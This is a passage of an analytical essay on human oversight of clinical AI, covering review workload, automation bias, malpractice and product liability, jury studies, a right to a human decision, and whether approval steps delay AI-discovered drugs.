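Common sense supports workload limits more than direct evidence does. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were associated with more self-reported major errors, but it doesn't show that a particular cap on cases would improve review. There is some evidence on how long review takes, though. In simulations described in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half just editing notes, and an employer who bought the software to save time may be reluctant to allow that.

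Hospitals could find out whether their clinicians and AI make different mistakes before relying on one to check the other. Amoei and colleagues propose an audit that compares both with the right answer on the same cases. Doing this well would be expensive because it takes many cases. Under their suggested threshold, and at the error rates in their example, a clinician and an AI whose errors really were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A small hospital couldn't audit that many cases, so manufacturers or groups of hospitals would probably have to share the work.

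None of the four claims requires the checker to be a person. In the test with 200 radiology reports, GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the planted errors, about as many as the less senior doctors. It took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest human reader took 25.1. Newer models would probably do better. There is still some reason to prefer a human for now, because a checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from whatever it checks. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison on 2,133 written cases, in which physicians' errors differed more from a model's than two models' errors differed from each other. But this advantage depends on how the models happen to fail, and developers could build a second model specifically to fail differently.

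## The argument that someone must answer for the decision

Suppose a hospital had an AI system so accurate that a doctor's review introduced as many errors as it corrected. The argument from errors would then give no reason for the review. Many people would still want a doctor to be responsible for each decision, for reasons that go roughly like this:

1. When a clinical decision harms a patient, someone owes that patient an explanation and, if the decision was wrongful, a remedy.
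2. Only a person or an organization can provide these. Software has no money to pay and no licence to lose, and no court can punish it for lying.
3. So a person or an organization must stand behind every clinical decision.

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't require a clinician, or require anyone to look at a decision before it takes effect. Hospital laboratories measure potassium in thousands of blood samples, and software already releases many unremarkable results to the ward before anyone has seen them. US rules still make a laboratory director responsible for those results. Similarly, an official can answer for a grant lottery without choosing the winners.

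The argument for case-by-case review needs a further premise, such as that only somebody who considered the case at the time can explain the decision. But a doctor who spent ten seconds on an output can't explain much either. Two years later, a log of the model's version, inputs and output may help the patient's lawyer more than the doctor's memory does.

A better candidate reason is that people take more care when they must answer personally for a decision. In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors if they expected to justify their overall performance or accuracy. Laux and Ruschemeier also list accountability for outcomes among the factors that affect automation bias. This supports holding a reviewer responsible if a hospital relies on one, but it doesn't show that the hospital needs a reviewer.

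### One missed bleed, three kinds of liability

Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department at night with a sudden headache. The hospital's AI tool for head CTs doesn't flag her scan, so the scan waits in the queue. Four hours later a radiologist reports it as normal. The tool and the radiologist have both missed a small bleed, and the next day a larger one leaves her unable to speak.

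She could sue the radiologist for malpractice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in both the United States and Germany she would have to prove a duty of care, a breach and a causal link to her injury. A breach means the radiologist did less than a reasonably careful colleague would have done. In the United States, a jury usually decides this after hearing rival experts. In Germany, a judge decides, and the opinion of a court-appointed expert often settles the matter.

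If an AI tool misses something on a scan, that doesn't excuse the radiologist, who had to read the scan anyway. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) raises the possibility that the standard of care will come to include AI, in which case a radiologist might also have to explain why they didn't use it.

The hospital may have to pay for the radiologist's negligence if it employs them, and it can also be negligent itself, for example by buying a bad tool or ignoring complaints about it. Patients may also be able to sue the tool's maker under product liability law, which covers defects in design, manufacture or warnings, though American courts haven't agreed on when software counts as a product. Federal law blocks many claims over devices with premarket approval, but usually not over those with 510(k) clearance, which most AI devices have.

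| What the evidence shows | Who is most likely to pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A competent radiologist would have seen the bleed | The radiologist or their employer | Malpractice |
| The hospital told staff to leave unflagged scans for hours, against the maker's instructions | The hospital | Its own negligence |
| The tool missed far more small bleeds than its maker disclosed | The maker | Product liability |
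| The bleed was too faint for a competent radiologist, and the tool worked as described | Probably nobody | No negligence and no defect |

More than one of the first three rows can be true, and the woman must still show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped her, which may be difficult. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of the ethical and legal literature, warns that AI's opacity makes it harder to establish what caused an error.

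A doctor's involvement can also protect a product's maker. Most US states let the maker of a prescription drug or device meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. Contracts can have a similar effect. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama case over a patient's death after heart screening, in which the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A rule that requires a doctor's approval may therefore make it harder for patients to recover damages from a company that built faulty software.

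In the last row of the table, the woman has a serious injury and nobody to sue, although a doctor reviewed her scan. To compensate her, a country needs something other than lawsuits. New Zealand pays for many treatment injuries through a public scheme, regardless of fault, and largely bars patients from suing. Because the scheme doesn't identify who was at fault, patients depend on regulators and complaints bodies for an explanation.

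### The new European rules on defective products

European patients will find it easier to claim against a product's maker under EU Directive 2024/2853, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026. The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. As under the 1985 directive, the maker is liable for a defect even if it took every reasonable care.

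Suppose the woman's hospital is in Lyon and bought a new tool in 2027. She would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It must also presume a defect if the tool fails to meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm. From August 2028 those requirements should include the AI Act's design rules for human oversight, so a missing override could count against the maker.

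Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove the defect or the causal link. She then only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the directive, the radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient for a defect, although the maker may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards. A licence clause like the one in Alabama can't take away the patient's claim. A hospital that builds its own tool counts as a manufacturer, which partly fills a gap in the AI Act's coverage of such tools.

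However, a product that gives a wrong answer is defective only if it fails to provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the maker discloses that its tool misses 5% of bleeds, and it does miss 5%, a court could decide that this patient was among the 5% and that the tool was not defective. Makers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict that defence.

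The directive doesn't cover negligence by doctors, which national law still governs. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to help people prove fault in cases involving AI, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it. So a European patient may soon find it easier to sue the company than the hospital.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

There have been too few trials over clinical AI to know how real juries treat it. Michael Bernstein and colleagues therefore asked members of the public to act as jurors in a study that *NEJM AI* published in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people took part. In one of the two cases, a radiologist missed a stroke patient's brain bleed. The 652 people who read it were randomly assigned to one of five versions, which gave these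 results:

| What the AI did | What participants learned about its errors | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | Not applicable | 56.3% |
| It missed the bleed too | Nothing | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too | How often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nothing | 72.9% |
| It found the bleed | That half its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. Compared with having no AI, overruling a correct flag lost the radiologist the support of roughly one juror in six. When the AI made the same mistake, it helped the radiologist little, and with only about 130 people per version, that difference could easily be chance. Telling jurors how often the AI made errors helped much more. A radiologist's lawyer would therefore want those figures in evidence, which would require the AI's maker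 to have measured them.

In a second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. Half the 282 participants read that the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the flag, and the other half read that the radiologist looked both before and after. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of the first group thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% of the second.

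Hospitals might therefore ask for two readings mainly to protect themselves in court. An independent first reading has some value as a safeguard, but in the story it changed nothing for the patient. It also takes time, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

Tacconelli and colleagues found a similar result for treatment advice. They gave 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy dose harmed her. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

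| The doctor's decision | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected the AI's standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted the AI's nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected the AI's nonstandard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law, which traditionally favours standard care, would deter doctors from following unusual advice from AI. In this experiment, a doctor who chose the standard dose against the AI's advice did no better than one who followed the AI. The doctor who rejected the AI's standard advice scored lowest in every group.

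These are people's reactions to short written scenarios. A real jury hears experts and deliberates, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. The chemotherapy survey also dates from 2023 and 2024, when fewer people used AI. But doctors can become cautious without knowing exactly how a jury would rule. If a radiologist accepts a false alarm, the patient usually gets an unnecessary scan and doesn't sue, but if the radiologist overrules a correct flag, the AI's output becomes the best evidence against them. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients end up with anxiety and extra tests.

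This weakens the link between the two main arguments for human oversight. Reviewers catch errors only if they are willing to disagree, and doctors currently seem to face heavier liability for disagreeing with AI than for mistakenly agreeing with it. Unlike Skitka's students, who had to answer for their accuracy, doctors mostly have to answer for mistakes that lead to lawsuits.

### The moral crumple zone

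The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the system and the company behind it.

One example in Elish's 2019 article is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had rarely flown by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane. All 228 people on board died. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors. Elish argued that this focus gave too little weight to the automation, which had left them few chances to practise flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

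In a hospital, the crumple zone might be a radiologist with 90 scans to read overnight, or a doctor who has to approve an AI's output every minute. The hospital chose the workload and the company designed the screen. The reviewer's name is on the report, even though they may have had no realistic chance of finding the error. If accountability is the reason for requiring review, an institution can satisfy the rule by giving someone a job they can't do properly. The patient could then sue the wrong person, and the people who could prevent the next injury would have less reason to act.

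Elish's evidence is case studies, which can't show how often this happens, and there is still very little litigation over clinical AI to compare them with. The objection also shouldn't excuse a radiologist who had plenty of time and didn't look at the scan. But it is strong against rules that require a signature without giving the signer the time or information to check the decision.

### Making liability follow control

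The AMA's October 2026 liability brief bases accountability on "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm", as quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Developers would answer for design, hospitals for where and how they use the software, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't be responsible for protecting patients from harm they can't control, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The brief also opposes contracts that make customers cover the vendor's legal costs, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

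In November the AMA went further, Bettelheim reports, and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance, and hospitals or insurers to be responsible if they require staff to use a product that then causes harm. The insurance is important for patients because a bankrupt start-up couldn't pay for an injured patient's care.

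The principle is sound, but the November proposal could go too far. For software that needs a doctor's review, using it "as intended" should include checking the output. If the law protected doctors who hadn't checked, it would remove one reason to check. The AMA also wants physicians to keep authority over AI, and it is hard to claim authority over a decision without accepting some liability for it.

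Other groups also prefer that someone else bear the risk. Provider groups told the FDA in October that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, as Vaidya reported. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance because customers can't easily see the flaws. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring duties that aren't based on a product's actual risk. The providers are right that a hospital can't inspect a model's training data, but only the hospital knows about changes in its own staffing, such as moving two radiologists off the night shift.

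Utah's draft law, the same bill that defines meaningful review, turns some of this into specific rules. Nonalgorithmic describes two:

- If a clinician acts on a wrong AI output, the law presumes that they met the standard of care, provided that the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient can defeat the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught it. Hospitals and developers get no such protection.
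- If a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, whoever controls it is treated as a health care provider and can be sued for malpractice. The patient can recover the full amount from any one controller.

The presumption would be little help to the radiologist who missed the bleed, because the bleed was on the scan. It would be more help to a doctor who relied on an AI summary that left out a drug allergy without any sign of the omission. Doctors might therefore prefer a screen that shows them less, since it would strengthen their defence. Developers would still have reason to disclose more, because the presumption doesn't cover them.

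Under the second rule, the patient doesn't have to work out which company failed, but the rule's scope is uncertain. A controller includes anyone with the "practical ability" to configure, constrain or disable the system. Nonalgorithmic notes that the draft doesn't rule out a hospital that configures a system. Read literally, the definition might even include a nurse with access to the stop button. That would recreate the moral crumple zone, which the law otherwise does much to avoid, so the legislature should probably limit the definition to organizations.

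A legislature can make someone answer for every decision without requiring a clinician to review it. Under Utah's draft rule, even a temporary agreement with the state couldn't waive malpractice liability. The Cicero Institute's model act would also make someone accountable, by licensing the company as a provider, but it would cap the non-economic damages, such as those for pain, that patients could recover from companies in a regulatory sandbox. Some companies accept liability voluntarily. The maker of IDx-DR, an autonomous eye test, carries malpractice insurance for it.

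### Is there a right to a human decision?

A company can answer for a decision after the fact. A right to a human decision would instead let patients insist that a person decide, even if the software were more accurate and its maker had promised to pay for every mistake.

The closest provision in European law is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European data protection authorities cite decisions about access to health services as an example. They also say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

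The exceptions are broad, and allow an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Decisions based on health data are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. If the basis is consent or a contract, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A clinic could therefore offer a fully automated eye test to patients who agree to it, as long as someone is available to intervene if a patient objects.

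In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can make an automated decision even when a human takes the final step. A bank had refused a loan to a person with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 of the GDPR by leaving the last step to the bank, and the bank couldn't have explained how SCHUFA reached the score.

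The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells hospitals a risk score if the hospitals nearly always follow it. A doctor's signature would then not be enough to avoid Article 22. But the case concerned contracts, and the court might not extend its reasoning to a doctor who has examined the patient. The AI Act does not fill this gap either, because its right to an explanation covers only systems on the Annex III list, which leaves out most medical devices.

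Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether people should have a broader right. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. Doctors do become patients, and one who has been seriously ill may be better at discussing whether another round of chemotherapy is worth it. But the argument is weaker for reading scans, because whether a scan shows a bleed doesn't depend on whether the reader could have a stroke.

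In 2020, Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defended a more specific right, the right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They gave three reasons: doctors help patients form and act on their own values, AI can be biased and opaque, and patients may reasonably worry about what AI will do to health care and society. The first reason seems the strongest, and it applies mainly to choices between treatments. The second depends on the system, and better testing could weaken it. The third holds even if the patient is wrong about the future, just as a patient may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds that the doctor doesn't share.

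In 2020, the legal scholar Aziz Huq rejected a general right to a human decision. Human decisions can also be opaque and biased, and Huq thought people would often be better served by a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. This objection is strong in medicine, where few patients would want a person instead of an analyser to estimate their potassium level. A patient who insists on a less accurate human reading may also use specialist time that somebody else needs.

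Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act's concern with automation bias could reflect a choice to put human autonomy first, even if this means occasional human error. A society might reasonably make that choice for courts or policing. But in medicine the patient bears most of the harm from such errors, so the patient should usually decide whether to accept that risk.

Even a strong right to a human decision wouldn't justify compulsory review, because the right belongs to the patient, who can waive it. It could support a rule that hospitals must offer a human decision to anyone who asks, much as Doctronic's patients in Utah can ask for a human review at any point. But it wouldn't justify stopping a well-informed adult from accepting the software's decision. Nor would it help a patient who wants a doctor's judgment but lives three hours from the nearest specialist and can't get an appointment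 for months.

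## The argument that mandatory oversight costs lives through delay

Waiting months for a specialist is one example of a cost that critics of mandatory oversight see throughout medicine, and above all in the approval of new drugs. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI is making the discovery of treatments much faster.
2. The steps that need people's approval don't speed up with it.
3. Patients die or stay ill while they wait for treatments that would have helped them.
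4. This harm is greater than the harm that the steps prevent.
5. So lawmakers should shorten or remove some of the steps.

Supporters often leave out the fourth premise, but the conclusion needs it, because a slow step can still save more lives than it costs.

Critics have good reason to suspect that regulators are too cautious. An official who approves a deadly drug may have to explain the decision to Congress. If the same official delays a good drug by a year, the people who die waiting usually never learn that it could have saved them, and Congress holds no hearing. Milton Friedman made this argument about the FDA in the 1970s.

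### What supporters of the argument claim

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an early version of the argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He wrote that bureaucracy adds "unnecessary additional time" to clinical trials, and that regulators arguably should have approved the COVID vaccines in about two months instead of nine. But he also conceded that much of the slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work, which takes huge studies, so his optimism depended at least as much on better drugs as on lighter rules.

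The vaccine example supports his argument less than it seems to. The FDA took three weeks to review Pfizer's application. Most of the earlier months were spent designing the vaccine and running trials. The largest trial had about 44,000 participants, and researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch COVID. Approval in two months would have meant deciding without that trial's results. That might have been the right decision in a pandemic, but it would have required accepting much weaker evidence as well as cutting paperwork.

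Amodei's claims have since become bolder. In an interview quoted in Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), he speculated that trials of AI-designed drugs might take one year. By December he was claiming that AI would make Alzheimer's disease, heart attacks and mental illness "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The magazine called this impossible, because a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing. That is slightly too strong, since a drug that enters trials by 2029 could finish by 2036, but this schedule leaves hardly any time to discover the drug and none for a failed trial. Amodei's company, Anthropic, also has a commercial interest in faster approval. In October, its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026)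 described partnerships with six organizations that develop medicines, along with drug discovery programmes of its own.

Companies usually test a drug on people in three phases, and the last, Phase III, compares it with a placebo or another treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials faster and cheaper, thinks Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. She gives the example of osteoporosis drugs, whose effects are predicted so well by tests on rats that about 84% of them pass Phase III, compared with 58% of drugs in general. Yet those trials still need 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for them. Better predictions from AI wouldn't shorten that wait. The cost of the trials puts companies off, and only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage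 development.

Teslo therefore wants to change the rules, and so does the economist Tomas Philipson, for a different reason. He told Fox that getting through the FDA takes about a decade, most of it spent on trials of effectiveness rather than safety. Macias (2026), in *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*, reports an estimate from the free-market group Unleash Prosperity that cutting one year from the process would be worth more than $10 trillion. A figure that large must depend heavily on assumptions about drugs not yet invented.

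A 2008 study by Philipson and colleagues is better evidence. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. The economists estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from earlier access, and lost at most about 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. This supports the fourth premise for one kind of delay, the time an application spends at the FDA, although the FDA shortened that delay by hiring more human reviewers.

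### AI-discovered drugs in late 2026

The first premise is partly true. AI has shortened the search for some drugs but has not yet produced one that the FDA has approved, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on November 18, 2026.

| Drug and developer | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, now Takeda) | Psoriasis | FDA decision due in the first quarter of 2027 |
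| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Phase III; main results expected in October 2029 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Phase III; main results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Failed to get beyond an early trial |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | A disorder of blood vessels in the brain | Limited evidence of benefit; dropped |

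Zasocitinib looks like a good drug. It completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients in 16 weeks, compared with 14% for an existing pill, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Whether AI discovered it is debatable. Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its head of research has rejected the label "first AI-approved drug".

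The case for rentosertib is stronger, because AI proposed both the drug and the protein it blocks. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20 mL on placebo. In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had treated the first patient in Phase III. Newsroom America reports that Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-discovery spinout, raised $5 billion in November but hasn't started a human trial.

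The best-known count of trial results for drugs from AI-focused companies is by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues and runs to 2023. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 drugs succeeded in Phase I, well above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 succeeded in Phase II, which is about normal. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which AI predicts well. Phase II tests whether blocking the chosen target helps patients, and AI hasn't clearly improved the odds that it will.

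These samples are small. With 4 successes in 10, the true Phase II success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Many of the results also came from the companies' own disclosures, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out. Even so, the results raise doubts about Philipson's position, because the trials he wants to shorten test effectiveness, and AI-discovered drugs have so far failed those tests about as often as other drugs.

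### How much time instant approval would save

Rentosertib has spent much longer in human trials than in discovery. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the discovery work at about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years. The drug entered human trials in 2021 and will have spent eight years in them by the time the Phase III results arrive. The three-year Phase III trial needs about 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and treats each patient for a year, so recruitment seems to account for roughly two of the three years.

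The industry group BIO and its partners calculated average times for a typical drug from trials between 2011 and 2020. The table adds the usual time for discovery and assumes that every animal care or ethics committee takes two months and that no two reviews overlap.

| Stage | Average length | Time spent waiting for permission |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, laboratory and animal work | 4.5 years | 2 months (animal care committee) |
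| Phase I | 2.3 years | 3 months (FDA's 30-day review, then the ethics committee) |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 2 months (ethics committee) |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 2 months (ethics committee) |
| Marketing review | 1.3 years | 16 months (FDA) |
| Total | 15 years | 25 months |

If every approval were instant, the drug would reach patients about two years sooner, which is 14% of the total time. If AI cut discovery to 18 months with approval times unchanged, the total would fall to 12 years and approvals would take up 17% of it. The second premise is therefore correct, but the effect is modest. If software then replaced every committee member and FDA reviewer and decided instantly, but required the same evidence, patients would still wait about ten years.

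If a drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, delaying it by 25 months would lead to about 21,000 preventable deaths. Most of that delay is the marketing review, in which FDA staff check the company's data and factories, so removing the review would also have drawbacks.

The table also leaves out the time companies spend preparing for review. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), a senior official writes that companies submit more data than the agency needs because they fear a hold on their trial. According to the article, Phase I can take up to two years in the United States but nine months in China. The FDA's 30-day review can directly account for only one of those 15 extra months. The official also blames ethics review, the time it takes to enrol patients, and contracts with hospitals, which a faster regulator could do little to speed up.

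### Ethics review and the single committee

Ethics review has been slower than the two months in the table suggest, at least when many hospitals take part. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues described trying to run a low-risk observational study at 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics, where each site's committee reviewed it separately.

| What the committees did | Sites |
|---|---|
| Required review by the full committee | 31 |
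| Used the quicker procedure for low-risk studies | 10 |
| Exempted the study from review | 1 |
| Rejected it as too risky | 1 |

The median site took 286 days to approve the study, and the slowest took 798. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approval process. The patients at 43 similar clinics probably did not need such different protection.

Hospitals can reduce delay by sharing one review committee. In 2010 Todd Wagner and colleagues compared hospitals that used the National Cancer Institute's central committee with hospitals that did their own reviews. Central review was about 34 days faster and saved research staff about six hours per study. Most federally funded multi-site studies must now use a single committee, but hospitals still have to sign an agreement with the outside committee and check local matters such as staff training, which can take up some of the time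 saved.

Delaying a trial by a few months can lead to avoidable deaths if the trial is important enough. ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks, found in 1988 that aspirin combined with a clot-dissolving drug cut deaths within five weeks from 13.2% to 8.0%. Its organizers later argued that elaborate consent procedures in the United States had slowed recruitment, and that the delay had probably led to thousands of deaths worldwide. The estimate comes from researchers who were frustrated with the rules, but their reasoning is sound, because heart attacks are so common that even a short delay in learning how to treat them affects a great many people.

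The number of lives that ethics committees save is much harder to estimate, because nobody records the injuries that didn't happen because a committee asked for a lower dose. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the health department to work out how to measure whether these committees protect participants. Without such a measure, neither side can show whether the fourth premise is true for ethics review.

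### What trials and regulators stop

The benefits are clearer for the trials that regulators demand. Suppose 100 drugs pass Phase I. At the success rates in BIO's analysis, about 29 pass Phase II, 17 pass Phase III and 15 are approved. If companies could sell drugs straight after Phase I, patients would get those 15 about eight years earlier, along with the 85 that would otherwise not have reached approval. Companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons, so not all 85 would be useless or harmful. But without the later trials, doctors would struggle to tell which drugs were.

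Promising early results often mislead. In 2017 the FDA described 22 products that did well in Phase II trials but not in Phase III. Fourteen didn't work, one was unsafe and seven were both ineffective and unsafe. The agency chose these cases to defend its own requirements, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Doctors' experience is not a reliable substitute for a trial. In the 1980s many American doctors gave heart attack survivors encainide or flecainide because these drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that can precede sudden death. Researchers then compared the drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 patients. After ten months, 63 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo. This shows the risk in one of Teslo's proposals, to judge more drugs by surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements meant to predict how patients will do. A good surrogate could shorten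 an osteoporosis trial by years, but someone has to establish that it predicts fractures.

The most famous success of premarket review began in 1960, when a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as a sedative. The law then allowed a drug to go on sale automatically if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, refused to be hurried and repeatedly found the safety evidence inadequate, which restarted the clock each time. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but in only a small number in the United States. A careful computer program might have objected to the same gaps in the evidence, but the case does show the danger of letting a drug go on sale because the regulator has not objected by a deadline.

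### Shorter reviews that keep a human decision

Committees can work quickly when a trial has priority. In March 2020 the British RECOVERY trial of COVID treatments went from a draft plan to its first patient in nine days, with approval from both an ethics committee and the drug regulator. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. It also found that hydroxychloroquine, which the FDA had authorized for emergency use in March, didn't help. The people who approved RECOVERY worked under exceptional pressure and put other work aside, so not every trial could be approved this fast, but the nine-day start shows that deliberation accounts for little of the usual delay.

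**Review in proportion to risk** can save effort for the studies that need it. The British regulator aims to respond within 14 days to some low-risk trials, such as studies of drugs already on the market. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval. The sponsor notifies the regulator, which can inspect or stop the trial. Because the committee makes the final decision, it needs members who understand toxicology. The TGN1412 disaster is mixed evidence on whether a second review is needed, because one took place and didn't prevent it. Teslo wants the United States to copy the Australian system but let the FDA intervene in high-risk cases, such as new gene therapies. She says that Australian sites can start about twice as fast, though her source is informal interviews with industry leaders.

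**Shared approval** can remove duplicate work without lowering the standard. Since 2022, companies in the UK have submitted one application for each drug trial and received a joint decision from the regulator and an ethics committee. The Health Research Authority, which oversees ethics committees in England, reported that a pilot of this system halved approval times. Regulators in several countries also review some cancer drugs alongside the FDA, but each makes its own decision. The disadvantage of shared approval is that one committee's mistake can affect every site.

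In the FDA's new pilot for first human trials, academic medical centres, contract research organizations and other outside experts will advise companies as they prepare their applications. The FDA keeps the power to stop a trial. This advice could reduce the unnecessary data that companies submit, but contract research organizations get their income from drug companies, so the agency will need to watch for conflicts of interest.

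**Earlier approval with more monitoring** saves the most time and carries the most risk. The FDA already grants accelerated approval to some drugs based on surrogate endpoints. An FDA official signs the approval, and the company must then confirm the benefit. Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 uses of cancer drugs approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 20 of them. Patients with no other treatment might reasonably accept those odds, but they should be told what the odds are. Withdrawing a drug that patients already rely on is also much harder than refusing it in the first place.

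The US government wants to speed up clinical trials further. A draft FDA guidance from June 2026 explains when a company can rely on one rigorous trial, plus confirmatory evidence, to win approval. Jensen (2026), in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*, reports that the health department is also considering ending the traditional system of phases and is funding teams with ideas for faster trials. One continuous trial that adjusts as results come in could remove the gaps between phases, some of which companies spend raising money. It would also remove natural points at which an outsider can say no, so the plan would need to include other such points.

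**AI tools for ethics committees** could check whether a consent form is complete, compare the plan with earlier studies and list questions for the members. In 2025, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed language models built for this purpose, with the committee still making the decision. Little published evidence shows how often such tools overlook a serious risk. A committee could test one on old applications, including the one for the TGN1412 trial, and check what it missed.

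**AI tools for the FDA's reviewers** are already in use. In June 2025 the agency introduced Elsa, a language-model tool that helps staff read, write and summarize documents. The next month, employees told CNN that it had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. The agency's commissioner replied that staff didn't have to use it. Newer models make such mistakes less often, and a reviewer can catch an invented study by looking it up. Omissions, such as three cases of liver damage left out of a summary, are harder for reviewers to notice, as they are for doctors. An FDA official still signs each approval, but officials, like doctors, are prone to automation bias.

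The time these tools could save justifies testing them properly. If AI shortened the average marketing review by a quarter, patients would get each drug four months earlier, four times the length of the FDA's entire review before a first human trial. The agency could test the tools with planted errors, as a hospital could test its radiologists.

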